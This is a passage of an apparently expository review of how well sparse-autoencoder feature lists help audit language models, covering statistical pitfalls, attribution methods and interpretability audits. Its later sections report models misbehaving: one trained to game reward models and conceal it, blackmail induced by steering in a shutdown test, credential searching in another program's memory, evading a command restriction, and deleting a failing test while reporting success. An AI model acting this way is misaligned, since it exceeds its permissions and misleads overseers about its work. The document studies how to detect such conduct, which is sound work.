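- **Competitive:** members of the category differ between the two groups no more often than other genes do.
- **Self-contained:** no member of the category differs at all.

Suppose a behaviour comes with a change of writing style that shifts 40% of all features, including 40% of the deception features. The self-contained hypothesis is false because some deception features shifted, but the competitive hypothesis is true because they shifted no more often than the others. An auditor who rejected only the self-contained hypothesis would be wrong to report that deception features stood out.

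Goeman and Bühlmann prefer the self-contained hypothesis because its meaning is clear and researchers can test it without assuming that genes are independent. They accept that it can be uninteresting when almost all genes differ, as between cancer and normal tissue. Shuffling the samples and counting category members, as described above, strictly tests a third hypothesis, that no gene differs, whether in the category or outside it. Applied to a model's features, all three hypotheses are only about when the features fire and don't involve the model's output.

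### Thousands of tests at once

An auditor who tests all 16,384 features for a difference between two sets of text, at a threshold of 0.05, should expect about 819 false positives if no feature truly differs. If 100 features do differ and the test finds 80 of them, the list will contain about 814 false positives and 80 true positives, so about 91% of it will be wrong.

The usual remedy is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the $m$ probabilities from lowest to highest, finds the largest $i$ for which

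$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m}\,q$$

and keeps the first $i$ features. If the tests are independent, this holds the false discovery rate to at most $q$.

Testing many labels needs the same correction. If the auditor in the earlier example had tested 500 labels, chance alone would have produced up to 0.7 p-values at or below 0.0014 on average, so the deception finding would have been doubtful even if the whole dictionary had been the right background. In the survey by Wijesooriya and colleagues, 43% of analyses did not correct for multiple tests. When the researchers skipped the correction on one of their own datasets, 39% of the over-representation results were false positives.

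Authors also choose which results to mention. *Bias in microRNA functional enrichment analysis* examined 40 studies that used a standard method to find out what certain small RNA molecules regulate. The method always produces large numbers of significant categories. Several of the studies reported only a few that were easy to interpret, so their readers probably didn't know that hundreds of others were equally enriched.

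Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied a different correction to SAE features. The study tested which of the 512 features with the highest average activation, out of 32,768 in a dictionary for Pythia-70M, were associated with whether a film review was positive or negative. It gave each feature an artificial copy, called a knockoff, with the same correlations with the other features but no connection of its own to the review's sentiment. A classifier then used both the features and their copies. Any weight on a copy must be due to chance, so the copies' weights can be used to set how far a real feature's weight must exceed its copy's for the feature to count as associated with sentiment.

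At a false discovery rate of 10%, 129 of the 512 features passed. Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% are noise or spurious, but failing this test doesn't show that, because features with overlapping information can split the weight between them. We also don't know whether high activation helped, because the study didn't test any less active features for comparison. The verdict is also a property of the review, not of Pythia's behaviour, and the experiment didn't measure what Pythia did with any of the features.

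### Effects that shrink on new text

Choosing features and measuring their effects on the same data makes the effects look larger than they are. Suppose an auditor compares 50 texts that show a behaviour with 50 that don't, and none of the 16,384 features truly differs between the two groups. If the random variation is roughly bell-shaped, the top 100 features by Cohen's $d$ will still average about 0.57, and the largest will be about 0.8, usually considered a large effect. On new texts, the same 100 features would average close to zero.

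Some of Enkhbayar's supporting figures have this weakness. The features that passed had an average score 5.4 times that of the features that failed, using absolute values for those that failed. But the same score decided which features passed, so a gap was inevitable. Selecting the top quarter of normally distributed random scores would give a ratio of about 2. The classifier's accuracy of 77.4% was also measured on the sentences used to train it.

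The solution is to select features on one set of text and measure them on another. Guo and colleagues selected theirs on 7,063 prompts and measured all effects on 1,755 others. They also applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which left 39 features for the task that included the prompt about Turkey. The top-ranked feature was the one that barely changed the answer when they zeroed it. These methods made the feature's association with the task more credible, but they didn't show that it influenced the model's answer.

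### Where the categories come from

Biologists have compiled gene categories over decades, largely from experiments on what genes do, whereas feature labels are mostly guesses by a language model that has read a few passages. If errors in these labels were random, they would mainly weaken real enrichment, because some deception features would lack the label and some unrelated features would have it.

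A more serious problem is that the label and the ranking both come from activations. A gene belongs in the DNA repair category because of evidence that it helps repair DNA, so finding many such genes on an expression list adds information. Finding many "deception" features among the top features for a transcript about deception shows little more than that the labels are accurate. Labels based on the effects of steering with a feature would be more informative because they don't depend on when the feature fires.

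Feature labels also have no fixed vocabulary. One label might be "deception", another "concealing information" and another "lies in fiction", and the auditor has to decide which ones count. An auditor who decides after reading the list will tend to choose a category that fits the features on it, which makes the probability too low. The auditor should therefore fix the category in advance, preferably without seeing which features rank highly.

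### An atlas of two cell models

Researchers can use real gene categories with SAEs trained on models of cells. These models take a cell's gene expression as input, with genes in place of words, and learn to predict missing parts of it. In *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, Schuster (2024) automated the labelling of SAE features. The method compares cells in which a feature is very active with cells in which it is zero, finds the genes whose predicted expression differs, and tests which gene categories are enriched among them. This labels a single feature, whereas an auditor would use enrichment to look for a theme across a list of features.

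In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) ran enrichment tests on a larger scale and then tested some of the features causally. Kendiukhov trained TopK SAEs on every layer of Geneformer and scGPT, which gave 82,525 working features for Geneformer and 24,527 for scGPT. For each feature, the 20 genes with the highest average activation were tested against five biological databases, with a correction for multiple tests. Depending on the layer, 45% to 59% of Geneformer features and 29% to 34% of scGPT features matched at least one known category.

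The paper doesn't state the background set for its enrichment tests. Geneformer's SAEs were trained on a single leukaemia cell line, with about 2,000 genes per cell, so a gene those cells don't express could never be among a feature's top 20. If the background included such genes, categories typical of that cell line would look enriched for many features, and the match rates would be too high.

Kendiukhov next zeroed 50 well-annotated features, one at a time, at layer 11 of Geneformer, and measured the change in the model's output for each gene. Specificity was the average change for genes in the feature's category divided by the average change for all other genes. This ratio had a median of 2.36, and was above 2 for 30 features and above 10 for 6.

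These ratios measure how concentrated an effect is, not how large it is. The most specific feature had a ratio of 114.5 but changed the output for its own genes by only 0.208, while another had a ratio of 7.6 and changed the output for its own genes by 2.799. Some specificity is also built into the test, because zeroing a feature directly alters the model's activity only at genes where the feature was active, and the feature's category came from the genes where it was most active.

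The same test on scGPT showed no specificity. The median ratio was 0.98, and none of the 50 features had a ratio above 2. The real expression values had not been saved, so the test gave every gene the same placeholder value, and Kendiukhov suggests that this explains the result. The evidence for specific effects therefore comes from only one of the two models.

The last test used data from CRISPRi, a technique that turns down a chosen gene in living cells. Kendiukhov ran data on cells from 100 such experiments through Geneformer and looked for features whose activation differed from that in untreated cells. At least one feature responded in 92 of the 100. In 48 of the experiments, the chosen gene was a regulator, which controls the expression of other genes, and a database listed some of its targets. If Geneformer had learned which genes a regulator controls, the features that responded should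 be ones that fire on its targets. This was true for only 3 of the 48 (6.2%), far below the 30% that Kendiukhov had set as the criterion for success. If each test used a threshold of 0.05, chance alone could produce about two such results.

To test whether the narrow range of cells explained the result, Kendiukhov trained new SAEs on a mixture that included immune, kidney and lung cells. The count at the same layer rose to 5 of 48, but none of the original three passed again. Kendiukhov concludes that the limitation is in Geneformer, which has learned what genes tend to be active together but little about how genes control each other.

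That conclusion is plausible, but the test may have missed some regulation. The database lists only a fraction of real targets, and an average of 2.5 features responded per experiment, so there were few genes in which to detect enrichment. Kendiukhov didn't run this test on scGPT.

### Effects in the model and effects in the cell

Kendiukhov's ablation and CRISPRi results are compatible because they measure different effects. Ablation tests whether a feature affects Geneformer's output. CRISPRi shows whether one gene affects others in a living cell, and comparing those effects with the features tests whether Geneformer has learned that relationship. A feature for genes that are merely active together could strongly influence the model's predictions without representing any regulation in the cell.

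An auditor usually needs the kind of evidence that ablation provides. For example, a feature might lead a model to recommend a drug because the model associates the drug with recovery. Ablation could show that the feature produced the recommendation, but establishing whether the drug works would require medical evidence.

Starting from known categories can also leave out some of the model's most important features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Single-Cell Models*, Kendiukhov's summary of this and later work, describes an experiment that zeroed each of 4,065 active features at one layer of Geneformer and recorded which later features changed. Of the 20 features with the most connections, 40% matched no known category. An earlier experiment had excluded these unmatched features because it traced only 30 features, and the selection favoured annotated ones. An enrichment test on labels would miss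 them too, since a feature without a recognisable label can't count towards any theme.

### Testing for causes instead of labels

An enrichment test can provide causal evidence if its category is defined by causal effect. An auditor would count the top features whose ablation weakens the behaviour, rather than those labelled "deception", and compare that count with the one expected in a random list.

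On the Kobe Bryant prompt, for instance, the top ten features by activation and the top ten by effect would share three or more features by chance with a probability of at most about 0.016. That figure is hard to accept as stated because Templeton and colleagues hand-picked the prompt.

This test requires ablating features that aren't on the list, to give the auditor a base rate. A random sample of the other active features is enough, but it can't be very small. If 12 of 100 top features affected the behaviour and 5 of 100 random ones did, the probability of a gap that large by chance would still be about 0.06.

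## Do rankings built on causal estimates do better?

An auditor can also rank features by an estimate of their effects, by their connections to later features, or by how much damage ablating them does. The evidence is strongest for attribution computed from the model's gradients, which did better than activation difference in OpenAI's comparison. Even a ranking by measured damage can include many features that a second SAE trained on the same model would not contain.

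### Attribution through the model

Guo and colleagues compared attribution with several rankings that use only activations and outputs. They tested four models on eleven tasks, such as naming a country's language, giving an antonym and subtracting two-digit numbers. For each task, they chose up to ten features with each method, then ablated each set as a whole on new prompts.

In every combination of model and task, editing the sets of features picked by attribution changed the answer's score more than editing those picked by correlation, rank tests or regression coefficients. The advantage remained after the researchers divided each effect by the size of the edit, so it wasn't just a result of attribution choosing features that contribute longer vectors. In most combinations, attribution also did better than the difference in mean activation, the usual activation-difference ranking. Its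 lead over a more elaborate statistical ranking, the one used in the Turkey example, was less consistent, and in Gemma 2 2B attribution did worse on average.

Attribution was also better at identifying the feature with the largest effect. In 28 comparisons, the researchers steered each candidate at its highest observed activation and noted which one changed the answer's score most. Attribution had ranked that feature first in 16 cases, the statistical ranking in three and the regression coefficient in one.

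These tests suit attribution well because they measure the score of one known answer, and attribution estimates the effect on that same score. An auditor with a long transcript must first decide which words count as the behaviour, and a poor choice would give accurate attributions for the wrong output.

### Attribution through a classifier

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, got much weaker results from SHAP, a different kind of attribution that is widely used to divide a prediction among its inputs. SHAP considers adding the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and scores each input by its average effect on the prediction.

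The researchers trained a classifier to judge from GPT-2 Small's feature activations whether a film review was positive. If the classifier is linear and puts weight $w_i$ on feature $i$, the feature's SHAP value is

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(a_i - \bar{a}_i)$$

This is the attribution formula with $w_i$ in place of the sensitivity $g_i$. The difference matters because $w_i$ describes how the classifier uses the feature, while $g_i$ describes how the rest of the language model responds to it. Xie and Al-Moubayed ran the causal test on GPT-2 itself, steering each feature at the review's last token and measuring how much this shifted the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

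Across 116 features, the rank correlation between the size of a feature's SHAP value and the size of its effect was 0.26 for the linear classifier and 0.28 for a small neural network. SHAP didn't predict the direction of the effect for either classifier. The linear classifier's weights alone correlated better with the effect's direction (0.41) but worse with its size (0.10). When the researchers repeated the test on ten random samples of 20 features, no correlation was significant after correction for multiple tests, though a test on so few features could easily miss a moderate correlation.

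SHAP and two gradient methods, all applied to the neural network, agreed much more closely with one another, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. Finding the same features near the top of all three lists doesn't necessarily confirm the ranking, because the methods use the same classifier and can all reflect its mistakes.

A ranking can also seem accurate just by identifying which features are active. To separate this from ranking the active features correctly, Xie and Al-Moubayed ablated a set of candidate features for each of 100 reviews. Each set combined the top 20 features by SHAP on that review with the top 20 by average SHAP over 2,000 reviews. They then correlated both scores with the size of the ablation effects.

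| Classifier | Features compared | SHAP on the review | Average SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | All candidates | 0.414 | −0.269 |
| Linear | Active ones only | 0.202 | 0.285 |
| Neural network | All candidates | 0.345 | −0.223 |
| Neural network | Active ones only | 0.077 | 0.371 |

Ablating an inactive feature changes nothing, so the average score does badly whenever the candidates include features that are inactive in the review. Among active features, the review's own SHAP values had no advantage with the linear classifier and were clearly worse with the neural network. Much of their apparent success therefore came from information already in an activation ranking. They still added a little, since they kept a correlation of 0.15 to 0.18 with the effects after the researchers controlled for activation strength.

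The study also used activation difference, but only as a baseline for steering with groups of features. The researchers ranked features by the difference in mean activation between positive and negative reviews, then added up the decoder directions of the top 5 to 65, weighted by that difference. They compared the result with directions built from attribution scores, plotting how far each direction shifted GPT-2's sentiment and how much it disrupted the model's predictions. But they gave no numbers and didn't say which ranking did better, so it is still unclear whether SHAP improves on a plain activation difference.

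In another test, the researchers edited the reviews so that they knew where a change in sentiment came from. When they added a short clause with a sentiment word to a neutral review, SHAP scored a feature whose activation had changed above an unrelated one 79% of the time (chance is 50%). When they deleted a review's only sentiment word, it did so 52% of the time. They concluded that attribution detects a feature's presence better than its absence. Position may explain part of the gap, because the attributions covered only the last token, which comes right after an added word but may be far from a deleted one.

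These results are only weak evidence against attribution through the model's own gradients, because SHAP didn't use them here. Guo and colleagues found a similar contrast when predicting the effects of single ablations. Gradients nearly always gave the right sign, but a regression on last-token activations did so in only 17–35% of cases. The researchers counted a prediction of zero as wrong, and in three of the four models the regression predicted almost no effect for about a third of the features, usually because those features never fired at the last token.

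### Features that look alike

Sometimes several active features have nearly the same label, and an auditor has to guess which one matters. Goel, Kauvar and Turner, of Anthropic, give an example from a prompt that asked for the colour of grass in one word. Two features, A and B, fired on the same token in similar middle layers. Both had top-activating examples about green in computer code, and the logit lens gave green-related tokens for each. Inhibiting Feature B changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but inhibiting Feature A left it unchanged.

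(The features came from a cross-layer transcoder, not an SAE. As *Circuit Tracing* explains, this kind of dictionary learns to stand in for the model's multilayer perceptrons, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time.)

The researchers told the two features apart by looking at which later features each one influences. The model's weights give a raw connection $V_{ij}$ from feature $i$ to a later feature $j$, but many raw connections link features that never fire together. The method, called TWERA, therefore multiplies each connection by a factor $c_{ij}$ that reflects how much the two features are active together on real text:

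$$w_{ij} = c_{ij}\,V_{ij}$$

Suppose a feature has raw connections of 5 and 2 to two later features, with weighting factors of 0.01 and 0.5. The weighted connections are 0.05 and 1, so the second connection ranks higher.

Feature A's main connections led to features for hexadecimal colour codes, the codes programmers use for colours. Feature B's main connections led to features for naming colours in several languages, including one that makes the model write "green". The researchers then tried a prompt on which Feature A should matter, asking for the hex value of green. This time, inhibiting Feature A changed the answer, from 00FF00, which is green, to 0000FF, which is blue. Feature A affected the answer on this prompt but not on the first, so no fixed list of causal features could have been right for both.

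A larger test used ten groups of three to five look-alike features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt when the researchers inhibited it. They asked the language model Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates from most to least likely to be that feature, and scored the result by

$$\text{normalised rank} = \frac{\text{place of the causal feature} - 1}{\text{number of candidates} - 1}$$

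A perfect ranking scores 0, and a random order averages 0.5 whatever the size of the group.

| What Opus saw about each feature | Normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Top-activating examples | 0.457 |
| Examples and logit-lens tokens | 0.446 |
| Examples and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of four, a score of 0.355 corresponds to an average rank of 2.07 for the causal feature, compared with 2.37 for examples alone and 2.5 for a random order. The researchers rightly call the improvement modest. With ten groups, moving the causal feature from last to first in one of them would change the average score by about 0.1, which is as large as the gain over examples alone. They had also chosen features that looked alike, so examples and logit-lens tokens probably work better on an ordinary list than they did here.

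The same team used connections in an audit of Claude Haiku 4.5. In the scenario, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair, which gives it material for blackmail. Haiku generally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Several candidate features related to desperation had similar examples and logit-lens tokens. Only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation, while the others connected to features for discussing it. Adding that feature made Haiku commit blackmail, and adding any of the others had no effect.

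This result is useful to an auditor deciding which feature to monitor. In Che and Li's terms, it is evidence of control, because the researchers had to add the feature to a model that normally refuses. It can't show what would lead Haiku to choose blackmail without steering.

Ranking connections by size can mislead in much the same way as ranking features by activation strength. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, also from Anthropic, rewrites a small one-layer model as about 331 million connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs. The largest connection from the token "IN" to an output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This connection affects the model's output about a thousand times less than the most effective connections from "IN" do. Large raw connections like this one arise because the model passes many connections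 through a much smaller activity vector.

Ranking connections by their effect on the output probabilities moves "utions" far down the list. Deleting the 70% of connections with the smallest effects barely worsened the model's predictions. But the connections with large effects still include some that improve the predictions and some that worsen them. This probably matters less to an auditor than to someone trying to reconstruct what the model has learned, since a connection that worsens predictions can also contribute to bad behaviour. A greater concern is that TWERA only approximates this ranking, because it measures effects on later features, and large ones may not carry through to the output.

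### Predicting which features steer cleanly

Once auditors have a shortlist, they often test it by steering, which can disturb much more than the behaviour they are studying. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, asked whether inexpensive statistics could predict this in advance. The study steered 300 features in each of four models and measured two things. The first was stability, or how consistently a feature changes the output across texts. If $\Delta(x)$ is the change in all the token scores on text $x$ and $\bar{\Delta}$ is its average over the set of texts $X$, then

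$$\text{stability} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \cos\big(\Delta(x),\, \bar{\Delta}\big)$$

The second was collateral change, measured by how many features in a later layer shifted by more than 0.05.

Duan then predicted both from several groups of statistics. One group described each feature's vectors, including how close its decoder direction is to its nearest neighbours. Others described which features fire alongside it and how strongly its direction directly affects the output scores. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and measured values on features not used in the fitting.

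| | Activation strength only | Everything except activation strength | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability, GPT-2 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Stability, Pythia-70M | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Stability, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Collateral change, GPT-2 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Collateral change, Pythia-70M | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Collateral change, Gemma 2 2B | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

Activation strength had some predictive value in most cases, but adding it to the other statistics made almost no difference. The largest average advantage over activation strength was 0.39, in Llama 3.1 8B.

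The best single statistic varied between models. In GPT-2, features with close neighbours caused more collateral change. In Pythia and Llama, the size of the feature's direct effect on the output scores best predicted collateral change, while in Gemma the length of the encoder vector best predicted stability. An auditor would therefore have to steer a few hundred features in each model and dictionary to refit the predictor.

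The predictions were also only partly useful for choosing features. Duan steered new features on new texts and compared the features with the best predictions to those with the worst. In GPT-2, the features with the best predictions were more stable and caused less collateral change relative to their effect. In Pythia they were only more stable, and in Llama and Gemma they only caused less collateral change, by a very small margin in Gemma. These statistics also don't identify the features behind a behaviour, since a feature can steer cleanly and have nothing to do with that behaviour. They could help an auditor decide which steering results to trust.

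### When a large effect comes from the dictionary

Ranking features by the measured effect of ablation takes many more runs of the model and may not avoid all these problems. Delisle and Tan tested whether such rankings are reproducible by training several SAEs on each of ten models, changing only the random seed. They ranked the features by how much zeroing each one worsened the model's predictions on Wikipedia text. A feature counted as matched if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of some feature in another SAE.

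In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another SAE, compared with about 27 expected for a random 50. The most important features were therefore less reproducible than typical ones. The results were similar in four other models.

The cause is the dominant direction, described earlier, that very large values at a few positions create in some models. Call it $v$. In the simplest case where an SAE rebuilds $v$ from features that point only partly along it, two features have the unit-length directions

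$$d_{+} = \cos\theta\; v + \sin\theta\; u, \qquad d_{-} = \cos\theta\; v - \sin\theta\; u$$

where $u$ is perpendicular to $v$. If both have an activation of $a/(2\cos\theta)$, the parts along $u$ cancel and the sum is exactly $a\,v$. Removing one feature leaves a squared error of $a^2/(4\cos^2\theta)$, while removing both leaves only $a^2$.

With $a = 1$ and $\cos\theta = 0.2$, each feature has an activation of 2.5. Removing one gives an error of 6.25, while removing both gives an error of 1. Removing only one changes the vector more because nothing cancels the remaining feature's perpendicular part. Another SAE could use a different perpendicular direction and reconstruct $v$ just as well. If that direction is also perpendicular to $u$, its features have a cosine of only 0.04 or −0.04 with the first pair. TopK training doesn't favour either solution, since it limits how many features are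 active but not how strongly they activate.

Delisle and Tan offer two corrections. The more thorough one removes the part of each activity vector that lies along $v$, trains the SAE on the rest and adds the removed part back to the reconstruction. The simpler one keeps the existing SAE but drops from the ranking every feature whose squared cosine with $v$ is at least 0.01, which excludes 0.7% to 3.9% of the working features. The table gives the percentage of features with a match in another SAE.

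| Model | Whole dictionary | Top 50 | Top 50 after dropping features | Top 50 after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46.6 | 5.5 | 77.5 | 73.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 47.8 | 6.0 | 95.0 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.2 | 39.5 | 90.5 | 94.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 58.1 | 87.0 | 96.0 | 93.5 |

The two Gemma models didn't need the correction for ablation rankings, probably because the dominant direction accounts for less of their variance. Attribution was less reliable in these models. When Delisle and Tan ranked features by activation times gradient, the share of the top 50 with a match was 46% in Gemma 2 2B, 16% in Gemma 2 9B, 13% in GPT-2 and zero in Qwen. Integrated gradients did no better overall. For these rankings, they added up the absolute effects on every prediction in ordinary text. Subtracting the attributions for a harmless completion might cancel out many of the same features in an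 audit, but Delisle and Tan didn't test this.

The type of ablation also matters. The researchers tried replacing each of a feature's positive activations with another positive value it takes elsewhere, instead of setting the feature to zero. This raised the share of GPT-2's top 50 with a match to 83% without any other correction. In Pythia-1.4B, the share was still only 27.5%. Older SAEs that penalise the size of activations hardly had the problem, with matches for 95–100% of the top 50 in the eight models tested.

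Auditors who use public dictionaries may be less exposed to this problem. Delisle and Tan trained small SAEs on limited text, and some public collections rescale the model's activity before training. The researchers found that the dominant direction barely distorted reconstruction scores in Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, but they didn't check whether the features that rank highest by ablation in those dictionaries are reproducible.

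Ablating features in these experiments does make the model's predictions worse, but how much worse depends on how one SAE happened to divide up the activity vector. A large effect can therefore reflect the SAE more than the model. In GPT-2, the average ablation effect of the original top 50 features was seven times that of the 50 that replaced them after the simpler correction.

Delisle and Tan then tested both lists on the model's choice between "is" and "are". They selected five features from each top 50 and set them to the values they take in a sentence whose subject differs in number. They counted an edit as successful if it switched the model's preferred verb and a similar edit based on a noun other than the subject did not. Edits using features from the original lists never succeeded in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen. Edits using features from the lists made with the simpler correction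 succeeded 9%, 32% and 4% of the time, respectively.

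## Have activation lists helped auditors find hidden behaviour?

An auditor may need to know where to look more than what caused a behaviour. If a deception feature activates while a model reports its results, the auditor has reason to check the report, even if the feature didn't influence it. Such a feature can still reveal what the model represents at that point, and auditors can use it to find other transcripts worth reading.

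### When a clue is enough

A feature's usefulness for monitoring depends on how often it fires with and without the behaviour, not on its effect on the model. In an invented example, 100 of 100,000 transcripts contain a hidden behaviour. A feature exceeds some threshold in 60 of those 100 and in 1% of the other 99,900, so it flags 1,059 transcripts. Only 60 of these (5.7%) contain the behaviour, but a random sample of the same size would include about one case.

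A clue is also enough to form a hypothesis, because the auditor will test it by other means. Explaining the behaviour requires evidence that the model used the feature, and repairing it requires finding the cause, since suppressing a feature that only accompanies the behaviour leaves the cause in place. An inactive feature also doesn't show that a cause is absent. In the example, 40 of the 100 cases never crossed the threshold, and a cause for which the dictionary has no feature would never appear at all. Monitoring a feature that only accompanies the behaviour may also stop working after further training, because the behaviour could remain while the feature no longer activates with it.

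### The auditing game

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a test in which the researchers knew the hidden behaviour because they had trained it into the model. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that imitates human judges by scoring answers. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They used model-written documents to teach Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models make these errors, then trained it to exploit 47 of them and never to admit why. The model also exploited errors it had not practised exploiting, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

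Four teams that knew none of this investigated the model. To win, a team had to attribute the odd behaviour to errors in reward models and list the 52 errors. Three teams succeeded, and each made its breakthrough by finding the small part of the training data that described the errors. The fourth team had no access to the training data and failed. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions about the teams' relative performance, since there were only four.

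One researcher on the fastest team found the documents in 90 minutes using SAE features. The team gave the model sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features that became active. One of them fired most strongly on training documents about errors in reward models, so its activation list led the team to those documents.

The researchers then found that an ordinary semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query, found the documents just as well when given the same sentence. Both the sentence and the documents were about unintended behaviour in AI systems, so the features added nothing beyond what a search engine could supply, although the method had at first looked like a way to extract knowledge hidden in the model.

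The features did better on a second query. Suppose an auditor notices that the model has put chocolate in an omelette and wants to know why. Searching the training data with the recipe only finds more recipes. But the features active while the model wrote the recipe included some for reward-model errors as well as some for cooking. The researchers switched the error features on and off and concluded that these features were responsible for the chocolate. This is the best result for activation lists in the game, because the list led from a puzzling behaviour to its cause and an intervention confirmed the link. However, it is only one example, and the auditor still had to pick out the error features from the cooking ones.

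### Flagging transcripts during training

By 2026, Anthropic was using SAE features to search for problems in models it was about to release. According to the *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), researchers started with a list of concepts, including deception, distress and awareness of being tested. An automated pipeline wrote contrasting pairs of texts for each concept and used them to identify the matching features. The researchers then monitored those features on a fraction of the transcripts from the later stages of training, and a Claude model filtered the flagged transcripts for worrying cases.

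One class of features related to awareness of being tested fired for relevant reasons on about one in 1,000 transcripts from reinforcement learning. These features helped identify a few kinds of training exercise that made the model suspicious. In most of these transcripts the model had openly stated its suspicion, so the features were more useful for finding the transcripts than for revealing anything hidden in them.

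Anthropic then did this on a much larger scale for Claude Mythos Preview. It flagged a transcript if any monitored feature's highest activation on it reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set. This rule produces many false alarms when there are many features. If 50 features each independently flagged 1% of ordinary transcripts, together they would flag about 39% of them. Anthropic therefore had Claude group the flagged transcripts and discarded groups in which, for instance, the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. Researchers read the most concerning groups themselves.

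The system card gives three examples of what this found. In one, a "strategic manipulation" feature fired as the model searched the file system for the criteria for scoring its work. In another, features for stealthy investigation and for bypassing security fired as the model got around a restriction on running commands. The third involved a feature for guilt and shame. The model had to delete some files, but a bug had left it without the tool to do so, so it emptied them instead.

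These findings are useful even if the features didn't influence what the model did. A developer who learns about the missing tool can supply it without knowing why the model emptied the files. The findings are evidence that the method finds real problems, but they don't show that it finds most of them, because reviewing flagged transcripts doesn't measure how many concerning ones the features missed.

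### What the causal tests added

Anthropic followed up some findings with steering or attribution, which often changed the interpretation. In one test of Opus 4.6, researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem and a tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported that the tool had returned 491. Features for bugs and deception were active, which raised the possibility that the model meant to deceive the user.

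Anthropic then traced the answer with an attribution graph, a map of the estimated effects of features on one another and on the output. The model had already computed 491 while reading the question, and this result influenced the answer more than the tool's result did. Features for deception and mistakes fired on tokens after the answer, so they could not have produced it. They probably reflected the model detecting that its report was false. The activation list correctly pointed to a problem with the report but was misleading about why the model had written it.

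Steering gave a stranger result in Mythos Preview. A user had asked the model to submit a signed code change, but the model lacked the credentials to sign it and looked for them in another running program's memory. A feature for unsafe and risky code fired repeatedly and peaked when the model proposed tools for reading that memory. When Anthropic strengthened this feature, the model searched for credentials less, often because it stopped and refused to continue. An auditor might reasonably have expected it to become more reckless. Weakening the feature also reduced the search, but the model then tried ordinary methods instead.

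In some other settings, moderately strengthening the feature made the bad action more common, and strengthening it further made the action rarer. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the action and its wrongness. On this account, the feature can cause the action or guard against it, depending on how strongly it is active. Suppressing it in a released model might prevent some credential searches but also remove a signal that leads to refusals elsewhere.

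The researchers also studied destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. They steered the model with SAE features and with vectors for emotions and personalities, choosing candidates by their apparent meaning. Adding vectors for positive emotions such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Vectors for negative emotions and traits such as "cautious" had the opposite effect. Without steering, positive-emotion vectors were more active just before destructive actions than before harmless choices in similar transcripts, so the difference in activation was consistent with the causal effect found by steering.

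The directions that gave this agreement were not SAE features. For SAE features, Anthropic found it difficult to identify any clear correlation between their steering effects and how much their activations had shifted during the later stages of training. Individual features' effects also often changed during training. Anthropic gave no correlation coefficient, but the finding is directly relevant to lists like the one in the Opus 4.6 system card, where researchers inspected the features whose activations had risen or fallen most between checkpoints. That list was a reasonable way to look for unexpected changes, but it would have been a poor basis for deciding which changes had altered the model's behaviour.

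Both system cards report steering experiments on awareness of being tested. These used contrastive vectors, computed by subtracting the model's activity on one set of prompts from its activity on another. Using the vectors to weaken representations of being tested moderately increased some kinds of bad behaviour in simulated audits. This is evidence that the awareness affects behaviour, although the experiments didn't use the SAE features that had pointed to it in training.

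Other findings had no causal test. Mythos Preview once deleted a test file that its changes had broken and reported success without mentioning the deletion. A feature for knowingly breaking rules fired as it did so. A separate tool that describes the model's activity in words mentioned grading on about 10% of the tokens, but the researchers found no SAE feature for awareness of a grader. They suspect the dictionary was too small to include one. An auditor with only the activation list could have concluded that the model was not considering how it would be graded. It is also unknown whether those considerations led to the deletion.

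The same caution applies to a later claim in Anthropic's (2026) system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which reports that the model is aware, while taking some reckless actions, that they are transgressive. This claim describes what the model represents but does not show whether the awareness encourages the action, restrains it or does neither.

### Shorter lists from whole turns

Auditors could get better clues if lists contained fewer "boring" features. The turn-averaged SAE averages the model's activity over a conversation turn, so it gives one short list for the whole turn instead of one for every token. In Anthropic's example, the puzzle is to find the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9. The assistant answers 95, but the right answer is 88. The ordinary SAE's strongest features are about arithmetic, digits and number systems, while the strongest turn-averaged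 feature is about incorrect answers to number puzzles, which is a much better clue.

The judge model matched a list of turn-averaged features to the correct turn out of ten 74% of the time, compared with 95% for ordinary features, which often refer to particular words in the turn. But when asked which list described the turn more completely, it chose the turn-averaged one 77% of the time. Anthropic presents these results as preliminary. The better list depends on the purpose, and an auditor looking for a general trait would probably want the turn-averaged one.

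Averaging over a turn also hides when each feature was active. The incorrect-answer feature could reflect something the model computed before writing 95, or that it recognised the mistake afterwards. In the rigged-tool case, the timing of the deception features was part of the evidence that they hadn't produced the false report. An auditor could use a turn-averaged list to find a suspicious turn and then examine its individual tokens.

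### Putting activations into words

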